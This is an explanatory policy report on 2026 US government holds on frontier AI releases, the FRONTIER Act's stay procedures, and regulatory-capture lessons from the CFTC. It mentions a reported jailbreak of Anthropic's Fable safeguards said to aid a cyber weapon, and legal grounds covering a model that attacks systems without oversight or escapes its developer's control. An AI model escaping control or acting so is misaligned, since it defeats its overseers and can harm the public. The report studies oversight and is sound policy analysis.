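Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration built a system for testing new models, but OpenAI never received an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26 OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by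 customer", according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Began | June 12, after release | June 26, at launch |
| Legal basis | Export license requirement | None; a White House request |
| Reason offered | None in detail in the letter; officials' allies later cited a jailbreak | Security testing before a wide release |
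| Ended | June 30, after a Commerce review | July 8, when the administration cleared a broad launch |
| Length | 18 days | 12 days |

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the voluntary review framework called for in the June executive order, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who may see it among the things the public did not know. A coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen a preview, while most open-source developers had not.

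Officials may have made other requests since then in private, without leaving a public record. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had, on its own initiative, paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

### The security case and the charge of unofficial licensing

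David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense of the June 12 order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that this workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If that is accurate, the government had good reason to hurry, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

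Anthropic described the same demonstration very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company said it had received only verbal evidence.

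The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which weakens its case. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, and Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, notes that the restored model handed more requests to weaker models. Officials may have obtained a necessary fix, or Anthropic may have made its product less useful to get it back on sale.

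The security case for checking GPT-5.6 before launch is that doing so disrupts fewer people than withdrawing the model afterwards. Public accounts of the request mention no particular flaw that OpenAI had failed to fix.

Critics from across the political spectrum said the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows how to qualify for a license. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the arrangement might be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA is slow, but it has to decide on technical grounds, and a company can challenge its decisions.

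The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict models temporarily. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Much of the dispute was therefore about procedure, which the drafters of a statute can address.

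The executive order leaves the most basic procedural question open. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens if the 30 days of voluntary access end while officials and the developer still disagree. The developer can apparently go ahead, but after June 12 it could not be sure what the government might do next.

### Grounds for a stay

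The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The death and damage thresholds are only part of that test. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available.
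- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The first of these would have made Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 a legal defense. Officials could have checked that point by trying the same technique on other public models. This comparison prevents the government from punishing one company for an ability that other companies' public models already have. But one careless release could then lower the standard for every later model, so the law should let officials act against all comparable models together.

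The summary's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is ambiguous. It defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, not the harm itself. The definition could therefore cover any model that currently carries a foreseeable and material risk, even if a disaster is years away, or it could require the disaster to be close. A company and the Secretary would each choose the reading that suited them, so Congress should specify which it means.

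Even the broad reading doesn't cover problems that a reviewer would see more often. Suppose a filing omits the results of tests run with safeguards switched off. The reviewer has no evidence of a catastrophe and may never get any without those results. Or suppose testers find a jailbreak that lets beginners break into poorly defended company networks. That probably breaches the draft cyber principle set out earlier, but it may be hard to show that a single incident would cost more than $1 billion.

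Three separate grounds would cover these cases:

| | Incomplete certificate | Unresolved serious risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must show | A required item is missing, wrong or impossible to check | Repeatable evidence that the model may breach the legal principle | The finding in the FRONTIER Act |
| Who decides | Head of the review team | Head of the reviewing agency | Secretary of Commerce |
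| Length | Until the developer supplies the item and the remaining review time has run | Up to 45 days, once | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| What follows | The review resumes | Release, release with conditions, or a formal objection | The order lapses, or the Secretary renews or lifts it |
| Can it reach a model already on sale? | No | No | Yes |

The second stay would be half as long as the CFTC's 90-day stay of an exchange rule. When it ended, the agency would have to find an actual breach of the principle or let the release go ahead.

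### A worked timeline

The calendar below uses the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders and assumes Congress added the 30-day review period proposed earlier. A developer files on Tuesday, March 2, 2027 (day 0). In the first case, the Secretary acts on day 20 and then uses all the time the bill allows. In the second, the reviewer finds on day 20 that the certificate lacks some test results.

| Day | Date in 2027 | Emergency orders | Stay for an incomplete certificate |
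|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 2 | Developer files | Developer files |
| 20 | March 22 | Secretary serves a provisional order | Reviewer names the missing results and stops the clock |
| 27 | March 29 | Order in force | Developer supplies them; the clock restarts with 10 days left |
| 30 | April 1 | Last day to request a hearing | Original end of the review |
| 37 | April 8 | Order in force | Release can go ahead |
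| 60 | May 1 | Deadline for the decision after a last-day hearing request | – |
| 65 | May 6 | Final order replaces the provisional one | – |
| 155 | August 4 | Final order lapses unless renewed | – |

The emergency orders would delay the launch by 125 days, compared with seven for the incomplete certificate. At OpenAI's recent pace of about one numbered model every three months, a model held until August might be released after its successor. The bill sets no limit on renewals, and one more would run to day 245.

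Together, these two orders could last until day 155 at the latest. The bill's hearing rules can shorten the total, though only slightly if the Secretary uses all the time available. If the developer requests a hearing on day 21, the Secretary has until day 51 to decide, and the provisional order lapses a week later, on day 58. A final order issued that day would end on day 148. If nobody requests a hearing, the Secretary could issue the final order on day 31, and it would end on day 121.

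A developer can end an order sooner by fixing the model. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, requires each order to state what would end it and to describe the fix, if there is one. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift the order. A developer that solved the problem on day 80 and applied at once would have an answer by day 94, June 4. It couldn't release the repaired model under a new name, because an order normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

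A reviewer could also abuse a stay for an incomplete certificate. To gain more time, the reviewer could cite one missing item in March and another in April. The statute should require the reviewer to list everything missing at once, and should allow a second stay only if the developer's answer raises a new problem.

### Proof and the choice of official

In a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill's section on emergency orders doesn't define the phrase. Federal procurement rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard seems right for a 45-day order, when officials may have little more than a demonstration and a few test runs. It is too weak for a final order that can be renewed indefinitely. For a final order, Congress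 could require the Secretary to show that the danger is more likely than not real.

The burden of proof for a stay before release should depend on who has the information. The developer should have to show that its certificate is complete, which it can do easily because it ran the tests. The reviewer should have to prove that the model is dangerous, since no company can prove that a model has no dangerous use.

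Officials should also have to give the developer their evidence in writing within a day of issuing the order, with enough detail to repeat the result. The bill gives the developer this information only in time for the hearing, which could be weeks later. If Commerce had provided a repeatable demonstration on June 12, Anthropic's engineers could have confirmed the flaw and started on a fix that weekend, or shown that it was minor.

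Congress has not agreed on which official should hold the power. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule them. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day in July, would give it to the Homeland Security Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That department would consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Commerce is the more natural choice if CAISI does the testing, because the people who understand the evidence would work for the official making the decision.

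A Cabinet secretary shouldn't have to decide every case. A senior career official can judge whether a certificate lacks a test result, and letting that official order the short stay would keep politics out of routine paperwork decisions. The CFTC similarly lets its staff pause exchange rules.

The FRONTIER Act bars the federal government from restricting models for catastrophic risk outside the Act's own procedure, but this protects developers less than it seems to. The June 12 letter cited military-intelligence uses and gave no details of the security concern. An official who wanted to avoid the new procedure could write a similar letter, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was the real reason. Congress could close this gap by extending the ban to any other federal action that restricts a model because of what it can do, with a narrow exception for sales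 to sanctioned buyers.

### Publication and court review

The public learned what was in the June 12 letter because Bloomberg published it four days later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. A model could therefore be unavailable for 45 days without any official public explanation.

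The government has good reason to withhold some details, because an order that described a working jailbreak would help people use it before the developer had fixed it. But it could publish the model's name, the legal ground and the end date at once without that risk, and customers need at least this much. Greenberg Traurig advised companies after June 12 to trace every tool that might call the two models, including tools from outside suppliers. Those companies could plan better if they knew whether the interruption would last a week or several months.

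Publishing a stay on an unannounced model would reveal the developer's plans to its rivals. In such cases, the reviewer could withhold the developer's name until the launch, or for six months at most.

Under the FRONTIER Act, most court challenges would have to wait for a final order, which comes on day 65 of the timeline. The federal district court in Washington must then set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a ruling, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI lasted 18 and 12 days. If they had been provisional orders under this bill, both would have ended before a court could normally have considered them.

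The lawsuit over the June 12 order had a similar problem. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not a release of technology. Anthropic was not a party, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less reason to decide the question.

Legion's suit also shows that customers may want to challenge an order when the developer prefers to negotiate. An AI statute should specify whether they can. Letting every user sue would be unmanageable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but a business that had built its own service on the model would have a concrete loss.

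A reasonable compromise would let the developer go to court ten days after a provisional order. The judge would ask only whether officials had followed the procedure and had some credible evidence, and could look at classified material in private. The review would be shallow, since no judge can fully understand a model's cyber abilities in a week, but it would still catch an order based on no evidence or on an irrelevant regulation.

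### First Amendment objections

A stay could also violate the Constitution's protection of free speech. EFF, a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that computer code is speech. It argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns, particularly when officials impose them on one company without clear standards. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules.

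An order that stops a release in advance looks like a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court decision must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. If judges applied those rules to AI models, a 45-day order with almost no access to the courts would probably fail.

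They might not apply them. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that computer code is speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could defend a stay based on a model's tested hacking ability in the same way. Its defense would be much weaker if the stay were based on the model's political opinions, and a statute should rule out that ground.

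The FRONTIER Act has an exception that lets courts hear constitutional challenges to the emergency-order section itself, and to the Secretary's structure or authority, during a provisional order. It is unclear whether a developer could use this exception to argue that the law is valid but a particular order violates the developer's right to speak. Adding the words "or any order issued under it" would remove the doubt.

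Open-weight releases probably have the strongest claim to protection, because publishing a file of weights resembles publishing code more than running a paid online service does. A stay is therefore most vulnerable in court for the releases where a mistake by officials would matter most. For open weights, the law could require the government to go to court itself within ten days to keep a stay in force. That would satisfy much of *Freedman*, but the government would have to prepare a court case every time.

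### Hosted models and open weights

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of receiving the order. The jailbreak had surfaced after launch, even though the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards beforehand. A power to act after release is therefore necessary for hosted models, and it works, although it disrupts customers who have built products on the model. Withdrawal is an imperfect remedy because a rival may already have collected enough answers to train a copycat.

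The same order would achieve little once the weights were published. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them. If a developer published on day 30 and the reviewer confirmed a serious danger on day 31, it would be too late for the reviewer to act effectively.

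The CFTC rarely faces so harsh a deadline, because an exchange can suspend trading in a bad contract and settle the existing positions.

One solution is to have the developer host the model for 60 days before it publishes the weights. Ordinary users would find some of the jailbreaks and unexpected abilities that testers missed, and officials could still stop the release. Some developers would object that they have no hosting business and would have to pay someone else to run the model. They could instead give access to a few hundred outside researchers, which would cost less but uncover fewer of these problems.

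A stronger objection is that American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. If a foreign model with the same abilities is already available for download, holding back an American one mostly sends users to the foreign one. A stay based on danger would then be hard to justify, and the comparison with other public models would usually prevent it. The objection is weaker when the American model can do something dangerous that no available model can.

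### Use inside the company before release

Developers use their models long before anyone else does. If a company starts using a model internally on January 4 and files for release on March 2, its staff have had it for 57 days before the review begins. If an order stopped only the public release, they could keep using the model until day 155 after filing, for 212 days in total, and use it to help build the next one.

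For some risks, control before release matters more than the launch date. Keeping beginners away from a hacking tool mainly requires control over public access, but a model that might escape its developer's control can do so from inside the company. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict development and internal use as well as release. It doesn't give officials advance notice of development or internal use, so they would depend on the outside verifier, an incident report or a whistleblower.

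Anthropic is trying a voluntary delay. In the November 30 essay, Amodei wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. He called it an experiment. The wait ends automatically and no outsider can extend it, so it is closer to a notice period than to a stay. Two weeks is enough for a first round of tests if the tests are prepared in advance.

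A statute could build on this by requiring a short confidential notice when a developer begins wide internal use, followed by the same 14-day wait. The reviewer could then ask for early test results and, if they were alarming, seek an emergency order before the model had done months of research. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks and about a second delay on top of the release review. Applying the wait only to capabilities research would make the second delay less disruptive, because engineers could still test the model and work on its safeguards.

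Any order on internal use also needs an exemption for repair and safety testing. The June 12 letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these could include researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to particular people, purposes or forms of access, but writing the exemption into the statute would be safer, because it would then apply even when officials draft an order in a hurry.

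## Protecting the reviewer from industry and political influence

If a release can go ahead unless the reviewer objects, a company only has to keep the reviewer from objecting before the window closes. That makes capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, hard to detect, because a reviewer who doesn't object issues no order that anyone can read or challenge.

Companies can gain this kind of influence by hiring officials, by controlling what the reviewer knows, or by lobbying the politicians who appoint its leaders. Competition can have a similar effect without any contact between companies and the reviewer, if each launch makes it harder to hold back the next one. The CFTC's recent history offers some evidence on each route, although much of it comes from press reports and former staff with grievances.

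### Jobs before and after the CFTC

Brian Quintenz, the commissioner who disclosed the draft order against ErisX's football contracts in 2021, joined the board of Kalshi's exchange the same year. President Trump later nominated him to chair the CFTC. The Milken Institute's biography *Brian Quintenz* calls him one of the earliest leaders in Washington to recognize the value of event contracts, so Kalshi may have chosen him for views he already held. Firms tend to hire people who agree with them, so a regulator's later job in the industry is weak evidence that the prospect of it influenced his decisions.

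In 2025, while Quintenz was a nominee for CFTC chairman and a Kalshi director, someone emailed the CFTC to ask how it had decided to let PredictIt, another market in political contracts, expand. The sender's name was redacted in the released copy, but The Closing Line, which had requested the records, attributed the email to Quintenz, according to InGame. A separate InGame article reports that his planned chief of staff also asked about open applications. Neither account shows that Kalshi received any information. Quintenz had promised to leave Kalshi's board and sell his shares if he became chairman, but the White House withdrew his nomination that September.

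The allegations about officials who did hold power are more serious. The Block's *NYT investigation alleges CFTC purged staff who questioned Trump-tied crypto firms* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that drew on agency records and more than 30 interviews. According to the investigation, Caroline Pham, the acting chair until December 2025, and her senior counsel, Brigitte Weyls, intervened over staff objections to help Polymarket, Crypto.com and Gemini Titan. Employees were still examining Gemini Titan's application to open for business when Weyls reportedly sent them a draft memo recommending approval, a recommendation that staff normally write themselves. The CFTC approved the application soon afterwards.

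| Official | Documented tie | What the public evidence doesn't show | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Quintenz | Kalshi director while a nominee for chairman | That Kalshi received agency information | Promised to leave the board and sell his shares if confirmed |
| Caroline Pham | Joined MoonPay, a crypto company whose prediction market depends on Polymarket | That she expected the job when she helped Polymarket | Did not respond to the Times or NPR |
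| Brigitte Weyls | Became Gemini Titan's general counsel in March 2026 | That the company had offered her a job before the approval | Did not respond to the Times |
| Michael Selig | Represented crypto firms as a law partner before entering government | That past clients influenced his decisions as chairman | The CFTC told NPR it was committed to integrity and "responsible innovation" |

The Gemini Titan memo comes closest to showing a changed decision, because the staff had not finished their work. But agency leaders are allowed to overrule their staff, and they sometimes should. Without a written explanation from Weyls or Pham, an outsider can't tell a legitimate disagreement from a favor.

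The treatment of the staff is probably more relevant to an objection window, because a reviewer who expects to lose her job for objecting can simply let the deadline pass. According to the Times investigation, two officials had questioned the companies, and by Christmas 2025 the agency had put both on leave and under internal investigation. Three others who had enforced laws on cryptocurrency were reportedly treated the same way, and nobody told any of the five what they had done wrong. When asked about suspensions, the agency sent InGame an inspector general's report on a risk analyst in Chicago who had broken its telework rules. That may explain one case, but not the treatment of the senior officials.

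### Information, lobbying and the race to list

Outsiders often can't judge how far an agency relies on what a firm tells it. Better Markets (2025) requested CFTC records on QCX, an exchange whose application contained 23 items. The exchange had obtained confidential treatment for most of them, and Better Markets described the public parts as largely "rote assurances" of compliance with the core principles. The confidential parts may have been much better, so outsiders can't tell whether the CFTC was too trusting.

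The evidence of lobbying is clearer. Quintenz released messages in which Tyler Winklevoss, a founder of the crypto company Gemini, pressed him to prioritize Gemini's complaint against CFTC enforcement lawyers. Winklevoss offered to raise the matter with the president. According to the Times investigation, the White House dropped Quintenz after Winklevoss and his twin brother lobbied against him. In May 2026 the CFTC, with Selig as its only commissioner, asked a judge to cancel a $5 million penalty against Gemini, which the agency had accused of making false statements about its bitcoin futures business.

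Senator Elizabeth Warren set out this sequence in a June 2026 letter to Selig, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Her letter rests largely on press reports, so it adds little independent support. A White House spokesman told the Times that there were "no conflicts of interest". The lobbying is well documented, but nobody has shown why the CFTC changed its position on the penalty. The case is still awkward for self-certification, which works only if firms expect to be penalized for false statements.

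Competition can push exchanges to list contracts before CFTC staff finish considering them. Kalshi followed Crypto.com's exchange into sports contracts within weeks. An exchange that waits may lose the market to one that doesn't, and each unopposed listing lets the next exchange argue that blocking its contract would be unfair. Rivals also have reason to complain when the agency is lenient. *Duffy Cites 2,500 Unopposed Self-Certifications, Selig Calls It Fake News* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an argument at a CFTC advisory meeting in August. Terrence Duffy, who runs CME, had a separate grievance, because the agency had moved to stay CME's round-the-clock oil contract the month before.

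AI developers feel the same pressure. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He says OpenAI responded to the same problem by cutting its pre-release testing time. A compulsory waiting period would help, because a developer that tested carefully would lose less time to one that didn't.

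### Changed positions, empty seats and few findings

Selig was noncommittal about prediction markets at his nomination hearing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Likely Road Ahead for the CFTC Under Chair Selig* (2025). In his first public remarks as chairman, on January 29, 2026, he announced that the CFTC would withdraw its 2024 proposal to prohibit some event contracts and would oppose state regulation in court, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The agency also withdrew a 2025 staff advisory warning firms that sports contracts could expose them to state lawsuits. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists the changes.

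Either regulatory capture or an election could explain these reversals. Jeff Le Rich, a CFTC enforcement lawyer until 2025, said in NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) that the Trump campaign had partly run on being friendlier to crypto. Selig celebrated the drop in enforcement at a White House event in August, which suggests an open policy change rather than a hidden favor. A new administration is entitled to change policy for a whole industry, but overriding staff on one company's application needs more explanation, particularly when the company's owners do business with the president's family. That was true of all three firms in the Times investigation.

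Empty seats on the commission make such suspicions harder to resolve. By law the CFTC has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. It has had only one since before Selig took office in December 2025. The decision to stay CME's oil contract in July was reserved for the commissioners, so Selig made it alone, with no colleague who could dissent. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Agriculture Committee jointly asked the president to fill the seats. A Senate committee unanimously approved one nominee from each party on November 30 (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval*). Both nominations expire on January 3 unless the full Senate acts.

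The CFTC's inspector general has published no finding that industry captured the agency, but that is not much reassurance. According to the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the commission appoints the inspector general, his office had five vacancies, and its audit staff consisted of an assistant inspector general and one senior auditor. The office reported no interference with its work. Its list of the agency's main challenges for fiscal 2026 covers digital assets, staffing, cybersecurity, an office move and the whistleblower program, but not event contracts.

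Three House Democrats asked the inspector general to audit how the CFTC decided to withdraw the 2024 proposal and the staff advisory, according to DeFi Rate's *Congress Members Call on Inspector General to Review CFTC Regulatory Practices*. One of them, Dina Titus, had already complained in a letter that the agency ignored her petition (Office of Rep. Dina Titus (2025)). The GAO told Congress it would begin an investigation in December 2026, but only into the staff cuts. The evidence so far supports a serious suspicion of favoritism toward a few firms, but not a finding that the exchanges control the agency.

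### Why AI review would be easier to capture

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms on a budget of $1.3 billion, so the average firm supplies about 0.03 percent of that budget. Five AI developers sharing the cost of a reviewer equally would each supply 20 percent. Each would also supply much of the reviewer's work and expertise, and many of its staff's next jobs. Thomas notes, though, that outsiders can watch a dozen companies far more closely than several thousand.

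Hiring is the most obvious problem. Thomas's later article puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year. A reviewer earning $250,000 could quadruple her pay by joining a company whose model she had just examined. Thomas also proposes borrowing company staff for the committees that draft technical rules. They would bring current knowledge, but they would be writing standards for an employer they will soon rejoin. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests scholarships in return for public service, along with conflict-of-interest rules that would make evaluation a career rather than a step toward a job at a developer.

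OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its test methods with the companies it tests. Khan argues that this isn't necessary, since the government could acquire the access and talent to write tests alone. Doing so would probably be slower. A compromise would let companies explain how their models work and suggest tests, but leave the choice of test and the passing score to people with no financial interest in the result. Khan also warns that if a body can revise its own standards, whoever knows the technology best can keep influencing them. In AI, the people who know it best will nearly always work for a developer.

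Developers would also choose and pay their auditors under the OpenAI blueprint. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares such arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An auditor with five possible clients can't easily risk offending one. Some in the industry instead expect audits to be too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the House draft. Auditors can be strict even when the client pays them, but the client shouldn't be able to replace them after a bad report.

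Thresholds can favor incumbents even if nobody intends it. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier market. Thomas thinks the expense hardly matters when a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. He is probably right about fees, but delay and poor access to officials could still disadvantage a start-up, which may have only one product and no staff with security clearances. The reviewer should therefore publish its average review times for large and small developers.

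### Political control

A reviewer could be free of industry influence and still do what the president wants. Congress has traditionally barred presidents from dismissing the leaders of some independent agencies without good cause. According to Thomas, the president can now remove them at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case over the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. He concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another. A bipartisan commission would still have some value because a member can publish a dissent before being dismissed. But a president can also leave the seats empty, as has happened at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

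Secret criteria add to the danger. The executive order's voluntary reviews rely on classified tests, which Kristian Stout calls "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later" in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). He worries that officials could use the arrangement to pressure developers over lawful content, or to draw them into surveillance beyond what the law allows. Some tests must stay secret, since publishing a test for weapons knowledge might help someone build the weapon, but the capability each test measures and the consequences of failing it can still be public.

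Favoritism is easiest when only a few companies compete. Delaying one developer's model by a month helps every rival. Officials may have had good reasons for singling out Anthropic in June, but other developers might decide from the case that good relations with the White House would help them more than a better safety filing.

The drafter can limit such influence by requiring the reviewer to run the same core tests on every comparable model and to explain any difference in treatment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Cabinet secretary would make the final decision on an emergency order. That is acceptable for a short emergency, since someone accountable to voters should make that decision, but the secretary should have to attach the technical staff's unedited recommendation.

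### A FINRA for AI

The most prominent proposal of 2026 for an independent reviewer would copy FINRA, which brokerage firms have to join. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes FINRA as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can approve, edit or veto its rules.

Thomas proposed an AI version in April, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with a board of independent technical experts. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent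 helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. The White House circulated a draft order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

When most of the companies facing a regulator support it, the details deserve suspicion. Thomas has the most complete answer to that suspicion:

- Independent members outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.
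- Developers elect the industry members instead of each receiving a seat. (In April he had proposed a seat for every company.)
- Board members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.
- The government supervisor sets the membership threshold and can write a rule itself if the body misses a deadline.
- Money comes from a charge on computing providers, with a minimum and maximum in the statute, so that no developer controls the budget.

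His method of choosing independent members is weaker. Each candidate would need the support of a majority of the independent members and a majority of the industry members. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry members could block any candidate they expected to be strict. He wants independents whom the industry respects, but a right to be consulted would achieve much of that without giving the industry a veto. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a related problem, "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. It also proposes funding safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting developers fund only shared testing equipment.

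FINRA uses a kind of objection window for its own rules. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would use the same procedure to update AI benchmarks. This seems a good use of the procedure, because a bad test is easy to withdraw and ordinary federal rulemaking would be too slow to replace a test that new models had already beaten.

The Cato Institute article objects that such bodies rarely stay private. In 1934 Congress left securities exchanges largely to govern themselves, and William O. Douglas, a later SEC chairman, said that government should keep a shotgun "behind the door". By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more power over the industry bodies' rules and discipline. The Constitution also bars Congress from giving private organizations coercive power without real government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal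 appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

Blocking a major AI release could hurt a developer as much as expulsion hurts a broker. If a government agency has to review every such decision first, the private body loses much of the speed that justified it. Cato would instead create several specialized evaluators, each under an agency that knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests, and the government would still decide whether to suspend a model. Cato admits that developers might choose the most lenient evaluator. With about five developers, several evaluators would also struggle to find enough work and staff.

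The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a self-regulatory body, arguing that AI moves too fast for conventional federal rulemaking, though it recalls that the newspaper had earlier called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Thomas adds that a private body can pay market wages, whereas Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million.

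His claim that a private board would restore independence after *Slaughter* is only partly convincing. The president can't fire the board, but he can fire the supervisor who must have final authority over its binding decisions. A private board could therefore protect the people who design tests, run them and publish the results better than it could protect a decision to stop a release. Congress could assign testing to a private board and leave the power to issue a stay with an agency.

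### Comparing the safeguards

The CFTC cases give a rough idea of how much each common safeguard would help.

| Safeguard | Likely effect in the CFTC cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published objections and reasons | Someone would have had to explain the quick approval of Gemini Titan | Officials can write a plausible excuse |
| Cooling-off period | Could have stopped Weyls's move, but a narrow rule would have missed Pham's | Puts experts off joining |
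| Independent funding | Little, since staff fell while the appropriation stayed flat | Payers may gain influence |
| Outside petitions for a stay | Titus would have received an answer | Rivals may file to cause delay |
| Court review | Overturned the ban on Kalshi's election contracts | Rarely reaches a failure to act |

Court review is the safeguard developers ask for most, and it mainly protects developers. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a captured reviewer let a dangerous model through without comment, there might be nobody who could sue. The statute could partly fix this by requiring a signed decision on every major release, even when the reviewer doesn't object. The decision should include the staff recommendation, any dissent, and the reason for overruling it. Courts could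 then at least enforce the duty to publish a decision.

Petitions would address silence more directly. The reviewer could publish a short notice halfway through the 30-day window and let outside testers, business customers and state attorneys general ask for a stay of the release. The reviewer would have to answer each petition within five business days. A petition shouldn't stop a release by itself, because competitors would then file one against every release. Petitions should include evidence that the reviewer can check, such as a repeatable jailbreak. If the developer has not announced the model, the reviewer could show the filing to a fixed group of outside testers under confidentiality agreements.

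Federal ethics rules limit how former senior officials may lobby their old agencies, but they generally don't forbid them from taking industry jobs. An AI statute could bar senior reviewers from working for any frontier developer for two years after they leave. The bar should also cover developers' close business partners, because Pham joined a partner of Polymarket, not Polymarket itself. Since the field has so few employers, it would be fair to pay former reviewers during those two years. If five of 40 reviewers left each year and each received $150,000 a year for two years, the payments would level off at $1.5 million annually, about an eighth of the cost of employing all 40.

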